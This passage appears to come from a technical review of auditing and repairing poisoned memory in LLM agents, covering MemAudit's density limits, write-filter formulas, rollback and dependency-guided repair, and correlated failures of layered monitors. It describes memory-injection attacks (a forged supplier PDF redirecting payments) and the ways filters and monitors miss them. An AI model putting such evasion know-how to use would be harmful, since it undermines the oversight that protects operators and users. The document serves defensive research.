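According to Tan and colleagues, poisoned records that support each other weaken both scores. The replay score drops to zero, as in the two-record example. The contradiction score weakens because each contradiction counts against both records involved. Suppose a group of similar records contains g good and p poisoned ones, and every good record contradicts every poisoned one equally. Each poisoned record then has g contradictions, and each good record has p. With four good records and one poisoned, the ratio is 4 to 1. With three good and two poisoned, it falls to 3 to 2. Once the poisoned records are in the majority, the good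 ones look more suspicious.

A fixed cut-off on the contradiction score also limits how much poison an audit can flag. Tan and colleagues mention flagging records that score more than two standard deviations above the average. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie that far above their average, so this rule can't flag all the poison in a store where a quarter of the records are poisoned, however obvious the poison is. The match with the measured limit may be a coincidence, because MemAudit ranks records and doesn't need this cut-off.

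None of this fully explains why the failure is so sudden. If the agent retrieved five records at random, the chance of getting two or more poisoned ones would rise only from 26% to 37% as the contamination ratio went from 0.20 to 0.25. Retrieval isn't random, though, and the attacker designs records to appear together. The number of records removed might also be a cause. An audit that always deleted the same number would fail abruptly once there were more poisoned records than that. The algorithm removes the top-ranked memories but doesn't specify how many.

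That gap matters because, in practice, an auditor doesn't know how many records are poisoned. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a method for document collections that narrows the search to a few dozen texts, gives each a responsibility score, and uses those scores to set the threshold between poisoned and harmless texts. A memory auditor could set a threshold the same way, or delete records one group at a time and stop when the harmful events no longer recur.

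The contamination ratio of the whole store can also be misleading, because replay depends on how many poisoned records the agent retrieves together. If a store of 1,000 memories contains ten poisoned ones, all about toothbrushes, the ratio is 1%, but a request for a toothbrush may retrieve five poisoned records, and removing any one of them will not change the outcome. *Membrane* (2026) reports the opposite case, a heavily poisoned memory whose poisoned records were rarely retrieved. The memory holds examples that help a guard recognise harmful requests. Poisoning it at a rate of 20% raised the success rate of attacks on the guard only from 2.1% to 2.5%, in part because the guard retrieved poisoned records just 2.3–7.5% of the time. An operator should therefore treat a ratio of 0.15 as a warning level for the store and check the retrieved records of each harmful event separately.

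Poisoning can become denser after the attacker has gone. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes poison that persists in its original record from poison that propagates, when later sessions write it into new records or add it to good ones. Poison can propagate through what Liu and colleagues call a pseudo-positive reinforcement loop, in which the agent carries out a malicious action, nobody objects, and the agent stores the action as a successful experience. Each month of delay can therefore move a store closer to the point where tracing fails, which is another reason to freeze memory writes after an alarm.

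### Reasons to doubt the zeros

The harm score in these tests uses knowledge of the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's objective. For questions, an output counts as harmful if the question contains the trigger and the answer is E, F, G or H, the shifted labels the attack introduces. For shopping, the score checks for the victim category, the attacker's product and a completed purchase. Relying on this knowledge matters less for the questions, because any developer would notice an answer outside the expected labels. But buying a DenTek toothbrush doesn't look harmful, and an operator might need many complaints before recognising the pattern. A vaguer harm score would make the replay scores noisier.

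The same tasks supplied the harmful events and tested the repair, so the zeros show that the known failures stopped, not that the attack would fail on new queries. A fairer test would audit the events from half the queries and retest on the other half, which would expose any poison the first half never retrieved.

The choice of weight is another concern. Tan and colleagues compared weights on the same results they report, and 0.6 was best in all six combinations of task and model. With GPT-4o on questions, the attack success rate after repair was 46% at a weight of 0, then 43%, 34%, 0%, 29% and 32% as the weight rose to 1 in steps of 0.2. Such a narrow optimum could arise if some poisoned records outrank the good ones only at higher weights and others only at lower weights, so that a small range catches both. But that range is unlikely to include 0.6 in every store, and an operator has no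 labelled attack to use for finding the right weight. The neighbouring weights of 0.4 and 0.8, which left attack success rates between 19% and 40% across the six combinations, may better indicate what a new user would get.

For DeepSeek on questions at a ratio of 0.20, the attack success rate after the audit is 10% in the main results table but 0% in the density table. The density tables also list the same "before" rate for each model at every ratio, even for a store with no poison, where the attack could not have succeeded 70% of the time. Without the actual rates before the audit at ratios of 0.25 and 0.50, we can't tell whether the audit helped a little at those densities or not at all.

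Tan and colleagues equate attack success on questions with the error rate, so zero would mean the models answered every attacked question correctly. It is hard to believe that three models, including the small GPT-4o-mini, made no ordinary mistakes in ten runs. The zeros more plausibly mean that no answer carried a shifted label, in which case they don't measure how much useful memory the audit destroyed.

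All three models date from 2024, and there are no error bars or released code. A newer model might resist the poisoned examples better or imitate them more faithfully, and it is hard to guess which.

An independent test gave much weaker results. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, adapted MemAudit as a baseline for 150 tool-use cases in shopping, travel and customer support, again with GPT-4o. The faulty memories were poisoned, out of date, taken from another user or badly summarised. The adapted version removed 31.1% of them and kept 98.0% of the good ones. After the repair, the agent gave the right answer in 32.0% of cases. On 50 further cases, most with two to four poisoned memories, the adapted version removed 57.7% of the poisoned memories and recovered the right answer in 26.0% of cases.

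This happened even though the adapted version scored each replay with the benchmark's answer key and, when it found no candidates, could start from the memories already known to be faulty. In other ways, the adaptation may have put MemAudit at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues weighted the two scores equally and deleted only records with a combined score above 0.5. A record that fully explained the failure but contradicted nothing would score exactly 0.5 and stay in memory, as the supplier's payment details would have. They also calculated the contradiction score by comparing structured fields instead of analysing the text. The low removal rate is therefore weak evidence against MemAudit as designed, but it shows how much removal depends on the weight and the cut-off.

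In one of their cases, three poisoned memories supported one another by giving the same wrong name for a button on a web page, one as a raw observation, one as a fact derived from it and one as a ready-made answer. Removing any one of them leaves two that agree. The adapted MemAudit deleted the poisoned records, but the agent then named a different wrong button because the deletion had not restored the correct observation.

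### How strong a write filter must be

An input filter on memory writes can keep poisoned records sparse enough to trace in an audit, and the density limit determines how many the filter must block. Suppose that 40 of every 100 attempted writes are poisoned and the filter blocks none of the 60 good ones. To keep the contamination ratio at 0.15, the 60 good records must make up 85% of what the system stores. The system can then store at most 60/0.85 = 70.6 records, 10.6 of them poisoned. The filter has to block the other 29.4 poisoned writes, or 73.5% of them.

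The general formula uses four quantities:

- *a* is the share of attempted writes that are poisoned.
- *b* is the share of poisoned writes that the filter blocks.
- *f* is the share of good writes that it blocks by mistake.
- *ρ* is the highest contamination ratio at which the audit still works.

The stored records have a contamination ratio of a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]. Keeping this at or below ρ requires

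b ≥ 1 − ρ(1 − a)(1 − f) / [(1 − ρ)a]

If the result is negative, the poison in the incoming writes is already sparse enough. With ρ at 0.15 and no false alarms, the filter needs to block 29.4% of the poison when 20% of the writes are poisoned, and 95.6% when 80% are. The threshold comes from one study of one attack. If the audit works on the shopping task up to a ρ just below 0.24, the filter needs to block about 52.6% of the poison when 40% of the writes are poisoned, down from 73.5%.

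False alarms raise the requirement, because every good record the filter blocks increases the share of stored records that are poisoned. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested three filters on direct attacks (the user supplies the hostile instruction), indirect attacks (outside content carries it) and harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. The last two columns apply the formula to those measurements, again with 40% of attempted writes poisoned.

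| Filter | Direct attacks blocked | Indirect attacks blocked | Harmless text blocked | Stored ratio, direct | Stored ratio, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, a ready-made filter | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Against direct attacks, LLM Guard would leave the store slightly more contaminated than the incoming writes, because it blocks a larger share of this harmless text than of the attacks. It blocked only about 4% of two other sets of harmless text. At that rate the ratio would fall to 0.29, which is still too high for an audit. Only the Haiku judge meets the 0.15 target on both kinds of attack, and only narrowly on direct attacks.

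These figures come from general collections of injection attacks, and MINJA is harder to recognise. Dong and colleagues tried a GPT-4o judge that, with one prompt, missed every attack on the shopping agent. A filter that blocks nothing leaves the ratio at 0.40 in this example. *MemPoison* includes a control that rejects every write, which meets any density target but leaves the agent with no new memories.

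An attacker can also try again. If a filter blocks 73.5% of poisoned writes, the attacker needs about four attempts on average to store one record. If the attacker in the example makes four times as many attempts, the stored ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.41, even though the filter's block rate hasn't changed. Limiting how many records one user can add to a shared memory is therefore as important as the filter's accuracy.

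The size of the existing store also matters, since the formula describes only new writes. An attacker needs 177 poisoned records to push the poisoned share of a store with 1,000 good records past 0.15, but only four if the store has 20. New agents are therefore the easiest to poison beyond repair, but the operator loses little by resetting their memory.

### Rollback, filtering or a full clean-up

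When poisoning is dense, Tan and colleagues suggest rollback, stronger prevention or cleaning the whole store, but they did not test any of these. The right choice depends mainly on whether a clean snapshot exists and how much good memory the agent has gained since it was taken.

Rollback is the simplest option if the operator has a snapshot from before the attack. The auditor can look for one by replaying the harmful events on older versions of the store. If the attack stayed in memory once it arrived, searching 32 daily snapshots takes five rounds, because each round halves the range. A clean replay shows only that the known failures are absent. The snapshot may still contain dormant records, so the auditor should also check it for anything from the same user or document as the attack.

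Rolling back to a snapshot also removes the good records written after it. Suppose a store has 2,000 records, 500 of them newer than the last clean snapshot, and a person needs two minutes to check a record against its source. Checking every record would take about 67 hours, while restoring the snapshot and checking only the newer records before readmitting them would take about 17. If the newer records are mostly routine, the operator may prefer to discard them without checking.

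A second, different filter can rescan the records already in the store, which blocking future writes can't repair. If 30% of the records are poisoned and the second filter removes 75% of the poisoned records and 3.5% of the good ones, the poisoned share falls to 10%. MemAudit could then work on what remains. Running the original filter again would achieve little, because the stored poison has already passed it. Poisoned records that survive both filters may contradict their neighbours less, which would make them harder to audit than assumed in the calculation.

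A full clean-up is necessary when no clean snapshot exists or nobody can tell when the attack began. The crudest method is to empty the memory, which removes all the poison but also the good memories the agent needs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent then answered correctly in only 40.7% of the 150 main cases and 6.0% of another 50, most of which had multiple faults. Emptying the memory is reasonable if the agent can look everything up again. If it has spent a year learning users' preferences, the operator should instead rebuild the memory from sources and readmit each record that still has trustworthy evidence.

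Automated scans of the whole store reduce this work but still have trouble when poisoning is dense. DREAM, a method from Liu and colleagues, doesn't require a harmful event. It adds a little random noise to the numerical representation of every memory, scores how stable each one remains, and gradually lowers the retrieval weight of those that score unusually low. A memory can regain its weight if it later proves useful, so wrongly lowering its weight does less harm than deleting it. On a hospital dataset, DREAM cut the success of one backdoor attack by over 95%. But it defines "unusually low" relative to the store's average, and Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of records is malicious. Their three measures also aren't fully independent, since one is an increasing function of another.

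Provenance can sometimes replace tracing. In a MINJA attack, the poisoned records come from the attacker's own queries. If the system logged which user each record came from, the auditor needs to confirm only one poisoned record and can then quarantine the rest of that user's records, whether they make up 2% or 60% of the store. An attacker with many accounts can weaken this defense, but each account adds another chance of discovery.

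Whichever option the operator chooses, they have to close the route the poison came in through before the agent can write to memory again. Otherwise the attacker can repeat the same queries against the restored store, which will be smaller, so fewer poisoned records will push it past the limit.

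## Repairing the memory and the work that depended on it

By the time an auditor deletes a harmful record, the agent may have copied its content elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a travel agent whose memory held a stray note from another user, which listed the airline of a booked flight as Qantas instead of ANA. The agent had copied the error into its summary of the flight. One repair method corrected the pending answer to the user but missed the summary, so the mistake came back when the agent used its memory again.

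Deletion can also leave information missing. In a shopping case, a poisoned record raised one shop's price from $63.99 to $88.67, so the agent recommended another shop that charged $66.95. Deleting the record removes the false price but doesn't supply the true one, so the agent has to run the price comparison again.

### Telling the agent to ignore a record

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that telling an agent not to follow a bad record didn't work while the record stayed in its memory. They tested agents built on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted a preference for a risky tool in each agent's memory, waited for the agent to use the tool, and then corrected the agent in plain text. On later tasks, every agent went back to the risky tool in 100% of trials, while agents with harmless memories never chose it.

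The default system prompt instructed the agents to prioritize stored preferences, which worked against the correction. When Xu and colleagues removed that instruction in a separate test, the planted preference still determined the choice of tool at least 94.4% of the time, but they did not retest the correction without the instruction.

They also had an LLM summarise each conversation before storing it. This cut the share of planted preferences that reached memory from nearly all to 61–64%, but every preference that remained in a summary still worked. An auditor should therefore assume that a summary of a harmful record is as dangerous as the original, and block retrieval of both before correcting anything.

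### Dependency-guided rollback

Wang and colleagues propose a repair that starts once an auditor has identified the faulty records:

1. Build a provenance graph. Every user message, memory, plan, tool call, result and answer becomes a point, with arrows leading to whatever used it. The arrows come from identifiers that the agent logs as it works.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the step that wrote the faulty record, or from the record itself if the log contains no such step. An item that merely came later is not affected.
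3. Keep each affected item that has independent support, meaning at least one source that is neither faulty nor affected.
4. Delete the faulty records. Quarantine any later memory that lacks support and repeats a detail found only in the fault, such as a number or a date. Auditors can still read a quarantined memory, but the agent can't retrieve it.
5. Rerun the unsupported steps that the final answer needs, in their original order, along with the step that wrote the faulty record. Reuse everything else.

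In one customer-support case, the agent had changed a refund window from 30 days to 45 while updating a summary. The search reached 21 items. The repair deleted the summary and reran the step that had written it, which produced a new summary with the correct 30 days. Four later memories stayed in place because other evidence supported them.

### The supplier's payment details, followed forward

In the invoice example, suppose the agent wrote three more memories in July: a schedule for the August payment, a monthly summary and a note about the supplier's habits. In late July, someone asks whether the company has paid invoice 4471 correctly. The table compares what a careful auditor would do and what would probably happen under the published rules.

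| Item | What it rests on | Correct treatment | Likely treatment under the published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details stored on 30 May | The supplier's PDF | Delete | Delete |
| Plan to pay the invoice on 13 July | The invoice for the amount, the faulty record for the account | Discard, then rerun with a simulated payment tool | Keep, because the invoice supports part of it |
| Schedule for August, with the same account | The faulty record and a user's request | Quarantine | Keep, because the request counts as support |
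| Summary: "supplier paid in full" | The July payment and a user's request | Correct | Keep, for the same reason |
| Note that the supplier invoices monthly | Two invoices | Keep | Keep |

The support check is too lenient for memories that the agent derived from earlier material. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one sound source is enough to preserve a whole step, and give the example of a plan that sets a destination and a budget but has support only for the destination. For these memories, a user's request can count as the sound source, which may explain why 141 of 143 such memories in the main test passed the check. The repair quarantined none of them, so the test provides little evidence of whether quarantine works.

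The check accepts any memory that nobody has diagnosed as faulty, so an undiscovered poisoned record can also count as support. If an attacker plants the same falsehood twice and only one copy is found, the other may still support everything built on that falsehood.

A stricter rule would require a separate source for every important detail. The July plan would fail, because the invoice supports the amount but no sound source supports the account number. APEX applies a similar rule before a call runs, by tracing each argument to a permitted source. Nobody tested this stricter rule for repair, but the results suggest that being stricter would do little harm. When Wang and colleagues switched off the support check, so that every affected item counted as unsupported, the share of correct answers rose from 85.3% to 88.0% and the share of good memories kept fell from 100% to 98.6%.

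Rerunning the step that wrote a faulty record is risky when the source came from an attacker. In the refund case, the agent had misreported an accurate source, so a second attempt could fix the error. But the supplier's details came from the attacker's PDF. Rereading it might add the missing expiry date but would store the same account again, so the auditor has to mark the PDF as faulty too.

### Immediate recovery and recurrence

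Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same 150 main cases and 50 harder ones they used for the adapted MemAudit. They gave every method the list of faulty memories, so the tests don't show the effect of errors in diagnosis. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last question.

The closest competitor on the main test uses an LLM to plan the repair from a condensed log. The AgentTrace-style method, another competitor, traces causes through the log and repairs the run but deletes no memories. The last column below combines the two measurements into the share of all cases that the agent answered correctly both times.

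| Cases and model | Repair | Correct after repair | Wrong again on reuse, among those | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, GPT-4o | Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| 150, GPT-4o | Planned by an LLM | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| 150, GPT-4o | Dependency-guided, rerunning every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 150, Gemini-3.6-Flash | Dependency-guided | 73.3% | 9.1% | 67% |
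| 150, Gemini-3.6-Flash | Planned by an LLM | 74.0% | 10.8% | 66% |
| 150, Qwen3.6-27B | Dependency-guided | 66.0% | 6.1% | 62% |
| 150, Qwen3.6-27B | Planned by an LLM | 61.3% | 19.6% | 49% |
| 50, GPT-4o | Dependency-guided | 68.0% | 5.9% | 64% |
| 50, GPT-4o | AgentTrace-style | 54.0% | 3.7% | 52% |

With GPT-4o on the main test, dependency-guided repair produced more correct answers than the other method at first, but fewer that lasted. The order reversed with Qwen, and the two methods were nearly equal with Gemini. Each figure comes from a single run, and the GPT-4o gap in lasting repairs is only about eight cases, so neither method is clearly better at preventing recurrence.

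About 25 of the 34 recurrences with GPT-4o involved stale records, where a failed update had left the old memory in place and the new one missing. Deleting the old memory doesn't create the new one. The repaired session can probably still find the right fact in its conversation history, but a fresh agent has only the memory. No case with poisoned records recurred after a successful repair. The supplier's record is both poisoned and out of date, so the auditor should confirm that a fresh agent can find the correct account after the deletion.

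Rerunning every step prevented most recurrences but raised the average number of model calls per case from 5.7 to 24.0. Each additional lasting repair used about 276,000 tokens, or $0.83 at the hypothetical price of $3 per million used earlier. Cost matters less for repairs than for monitoring because repairs happen only after an incident, while a monitor examines ordinary work all day. Few companies would risk a second wrong payment to save that amount. The better reason to limit reruns is that they use tools again. The full version reran 75.5% of the original steps, compared with 12.3% for the selective one.

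### Revoking everything that came from a bad source

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) starts from a suspicious source, such as a file the agent read, instead of a faulty memory. That suits the supplier's PDF better. The system revokes every stored memory or summary derived from the source, then reruns only the steps that wrote them, leaving out the bad input. If it can't remove the bad input from one of those steps, it restores an earlier checkpoint and reruns every step after it.

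The main test used a scripted agent and eight chains of tasks. Revoking the affected memories stopped the attack, but the agent then failed every later question that depended on good information. Selective replay and full rollback also stopped the attack, and with either one the agent answered 75% of those questions. Where the agent stored separate memories, selective replay used 9 calls and rollback used 17. Doing nothing used 8, presumably to run the later tasks, so the repair itself seems to have taken one call with selective replay and nine with rollback.

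When the agent kept one rolling summary, selective replay always fell back to a full rollback and saved nothing. Good and bad content mix in such a summary, so operators who want selective repair should store memories separately. In all six runs with a small local model, repair removed an attack that otherwise persisted. Uyar published the work independently. The agent could only search and read local files, so the tests provide no evidence about payments or emails.

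*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) uses a similar order. It withdraws everything affected before rebuilding, then returns only replacements that have passed a check. A busy agent will lack some good memories during the repair, but it can't act on a bad one that the auditor hasn't reached yet. For the invoice agent, a few hours without July's notes would do less harm than another wrong payment.

### Checkpoints, full restores and gradual weakening

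If the agent has just gone wrong within a single task, it may be simpler to return to the point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what failed. The system restores the context and files, then adds the note.

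With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of completed engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Without the notes, the share was only 51.2%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. In that study, an LLM examined 95 failed runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

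AgentRewind deals with ordinary mistakes, and its notes could be a weakness after an attack. A compromised agent might copy the attacker's instruction into its note and carry it back to the clean checkpoint. An auditor should therefore write the note, or at least read it. The system also relies on outside checks to reveal that a task is failing, so the agent would have no reason to rewind after a wrong payment that looks like a success.

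Restoring the whole memory store is the better choice when the provenance records are missing or most of the store is suspect. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested restores after attacks on the files that hold an agent's state. When an attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only copies in protected storage survived. Those copies restored the correct state after all eight attacks, but every restore removed the one legitimate update the test had added. Operators should keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

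Selective repair can lose good memories too. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues found that only 56.1% of repairs removed the poison and kept the good memories. Repair seems to work better when it uses provenance than when it scans the text. *memorywire* (2026) introduces a common format for memory operations and tests repairs with a score that falls to zero if the method leaves all the poison or wipes the store. Repairs based on provenance did best, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036 because the planted facts looked plausible. The same researchers designed the format and the benchmark, so an independent test might be less favourable.

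DREAM, the method from Liu and colleagues that scans the whole store, needs no incident to start it. In each round, a record that is suspicious or has not proved useful has its retrieval weight multiplied by e^(−λ), where

λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

Here s is the suspicion score and c measures how useful the record has been, both from 0 to 1. With λ₀ at 0.4 and k at 10, the best settings in the hospital test, a fully suspicious record with no proven use falls to about 1% of its weight in one round. But a record with no suspicion and no proven use also decays, to 67% of its weight after one round and about 14% after five. The details of a supplier that sends one invoice a year could fade before the agent needs them. A poisoned record might also persist if it keeps producing results that nobody recognises as harmful, since these could raise c and slow the decay.

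On hospital records, DREAM cut MINJA's success rate from 90.7% to 1.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy on harmless queries rose from 69.5% to 77.0%. On general reasoning questions, 12.0% of attacks still worked against DREAM, while a plain LLM auditor stopped them all. DREAM is reasonable routine maintenance for a mostly clean store, but it doesn't repair plans, answers or payments that relied on a record before its weight fell.

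### Selective undo before LLM agents

Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before LLM agents existed. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented RETRO, which repairs a desktop or server after an intrusion. During normal operation, RETRO records a graph of how each action depends on others. After an attack, it reverses the direct effects of the intruder's actions and reruns the legitimate actions that those effects influenced. Course notes from the University of Washington place RETRO in a line of similar systems that includes Taser (2005) and Warp (2011).

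*Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extended the approach to attacks that spread between machines. Their early prototype had to track dependencies across machines and repair network connections. Companies whose agents share memories or exchange messages face much the same problem, because repairing only one agent leaves copies of the corrupted data in the others.

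Dependency-guided rollback keeps RETRO's structure, but with less certainty about which work depended on a memory and what a rerun will produce. An operating system can record which program read which file, whereas an agent's log can only list the memories the agent retrieved or cited, and a retrieved memory may have shaped a plan without being cited. An LLM may also answer differently each time it is rerun.

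### Repeated payments and revived permissions

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint also makes it forget what it has done since. If it paid an invoice after the checkpoint, it may pay the same invoice again. In *ACRFence* (2026), a coding agent made a duplicate commit in all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that didn't.

Ordinary software guards against duplicates by attaching the same identifier to every retry, so that the receiving service recognises the repeated request. An LLM writes each retry afresh, and Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the new version may differ in content and form. The identifier may then not match, so the payment gateway should recognise duplicates by something the model doesn't control, such as the invoice number in the company's accounts.

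Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions that should no longer apply. Suppose a manager approves a single payment and the agent makes it. If the checkpoint was saved between the approval and the payment, the restored agent holds an approval it has already used. The same can happen with access that the company revoked after the checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and argues that most treat rollback as a useful feature without addressing whether it is safe.

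*ACRFence* prevents these errors by recording irreversible effects and consulting the record after a restore. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work, describes the remedy as a choice between replay and fork. If the agent proposes an action that it has already completed, the system returns the recorded result without acting again. If the action differs, the system treats it as a new line of work, which should need new authority. For the invoice agent, this leads to three rules:

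- Keep the list of completed payments and sent emails outside anything that a restore can change.
- Tie each approval to one exact call, and mark it as used in the same protected list.
- After a restore, apply the current permissions, not the ones in the checkpoint.

The company still owes the supplier, but a gateway that blocks any second payment for invoice 4471 will also block the correct one. A person therefore has to release it after confirming where the first payment went.

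### Effects outside the system

No change to memory recalls a payment or an email. The auditor has to deal with these effects separately:

1. List them from the records of the bank, the mail server and other outside services.
2. Revoke whatever can still cause harm. Containment should already have cancelled the agent's credentials, but the agent may also have shared a folder, given someone access or set up a recurring payment.
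3. Compensate for what can't be reversed. The company asks the bank to return the July payment, pays the supplier at the right account and covers any late fee.
4. Notify everyone who received something false or whose data the agent exposed. Tell them what happened, when, and what they should do. The supplier needs a payment date, and a colleague who relied on "supplier paid in full" needs a correction.

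Revocation comes before compensation because a recurring payment can do more damage while staff negotiate over the first one. Compensating actions need the same checks as any other call, since a hurried refund can also go to the wrong account. The University of Washington notes give two examples from before LLM agents: cancelling orders after the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and providing free credit monitoring after a university data breach. Cancelling an order can largely restore the earlier position, but credit monitoring only helps people notice misuse of data that has already leaked.

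The company should then report the limits of its repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a recovery claim covers only the affected items that someone discovered. The claim should list what the operator repaired and tested, and what remains out of reach or uncertain. The company could report that it removed the payment details and the August schedule, corrected the summary and retested the July invoice ten times. It should add that it couldn't check copies employees had exported to their own spreadsheets. The survey also recommends that users, operators and auditors be able to reopen a repair, which matters if one of those spreadsheets later causes another error.

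### Returning the findings to the online safeguards

An audit shows which safeguard failed to stop the harm, so the operator can change that safeguard. The supplier case leads to four changes, each with a test.

| Finding | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's PDF set the payment details | The memory filter blocks payment details from suppliers' documents | Submit the PDF, reworded versions of it and last month's harmless documents |
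| The agent could pay an account that appeared only in its memory | The payment gateway accepts only accounts in the supplier register | Propose a payment to an unlisted test account |
| The monitor compared the payment only with the user's request | The monitor also compares it with the register | Replay 13 July with a simulated payment tool |
| The company took at least two weeks to notice | Payments that the bank can recall for less than two weeks need approval first | Plant a harmless error and time its discovery |

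In the last row, both a safeguard and the sorting of actions change. An operator who left an action for later repair assumed some detection time. The audit measures that time, so the operator can compare it with the undo window.

The permission rule is likely to stay effective longest, because it doesn't depend on how the next attacker words the document. A filter rule based on one PDF may catch few other attacks, and every new rule can block legitimate work, so the filter test includes harmless documents.

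Writing the lesson into the agent's prompt is a weaker option. Xu and colleagues stored developers' rules separately from users' preferences and told the agent that the rules always took priority. With GPT-5 mini, the agent then followed the planted preference over the rules in 8.3% of trials on one framework and 5.6% on the other. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still did so in 63.9% and 100%.

The evidence that such feedback prevents recurrence is indirect. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a monitor flagged about twice as many harmful runs after an LLM revised the monitor's rules in response to past mistakes. AgentRewind's notes about failed attempts made a large difference to later attempts at the same task. Audits also have plenty to find, since in 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those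 runs, no agent acted on that evidence. A monitor that checked it might have raised an alarm in time.

None of these results shows how often the same attack succeeds again after an operator changes its filters and permissions. An operator can start to measure this by keeping every past incident as a test and rerunning it whenever the model, tools, filters or permissions change. If 30 reruns of an incident all end safely, the operator can be about 95% confident that the failure would recur less than 10% of the time under the same conditions. An attacker who knows about the new filters and permissions will change the attack, so some tests should use new versions of it.

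## Measuring what each layer adds to the others

After an incident, an operator may strengthen a filter or add another monitor. The value of the change depends on how many harmful actions it stops that the existing layers would have let through. The operator can't work this out from a layer's own miss rate, and the usual shortcut of multiplying the layers' miss rates can give a badly wrong estimate.

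### When miss rates can be multiplied

Suppose two layers each miss 10.5% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, the second also misses 10.5% of what got past the first, so their joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer lets through, is 0.105 × 0.105 = 1.1%. If both miss exactly the same actions, the joint miss rate stays at 10.5% and the second layer adds nothing.

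Real pairs can fall anywhere between. For layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. When φ is zero, the joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. If each layer misses 10.5%, a correlation of 0.1 adds about 0.9 percentage points to the joint miss rate, nearly doubling it.

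Layers built on similar models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine LLM judges and found that all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

Layers can also fail together because they read the same source. If a filter and a monitor both take an account number from the same forged invoice, using a better model for either one may not help. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same source were fooled together, and recommends counting the independent sources behind an approval rather than the votes for it.

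Hard cases have the same effect even when the layers have nothing in common. Suppose a fifth of harmful actions are well disguised, and each of two layers misses half of these but only 0.6% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10.5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 5.0% of harmful actions, because a quarter of the disguised ones get past both layers.

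### One rule layer and four judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication rule on 1,119 labelled actions, including commands that destroy data or expose credentials. Of these, 560 are labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions to warn about. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions to block.

The rule layer was the set of text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's own system. The four judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Every layer judged every action, even if another layer had already caught it. A live system that stops at the first alarm can't compare its layers this way, because later layers never receive the blocked actions. An operator who wants this comparison has to send blocked actions to the later layers too, without executing them.

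| Pair | Missed alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku but added much more to Opus, catching 52 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, while Haiku caught 30. Yang found significant correlations in all six pairs of judges, but none between the rules and any of the four judges.

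Yang added a judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of test actions, but its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

However, Yang couldn't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rule layer and Opus had only seven joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had set a standard for independence before collecting the judges' verdicts again, and none of the four rule-judge pairs met it. All four met a second, looser standard, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly related, so Yang rejected that standard.

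Why judges miss the same actions is also unclear. Hard cases explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest might come from similar training or from kinds of difficulty that the measure didn't capture. If the judges share a blind spot, another type of model might help, but if some actions are hard to judge from their text, the operator needs a layer that uses information beyond the text.

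### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the observed joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce P.

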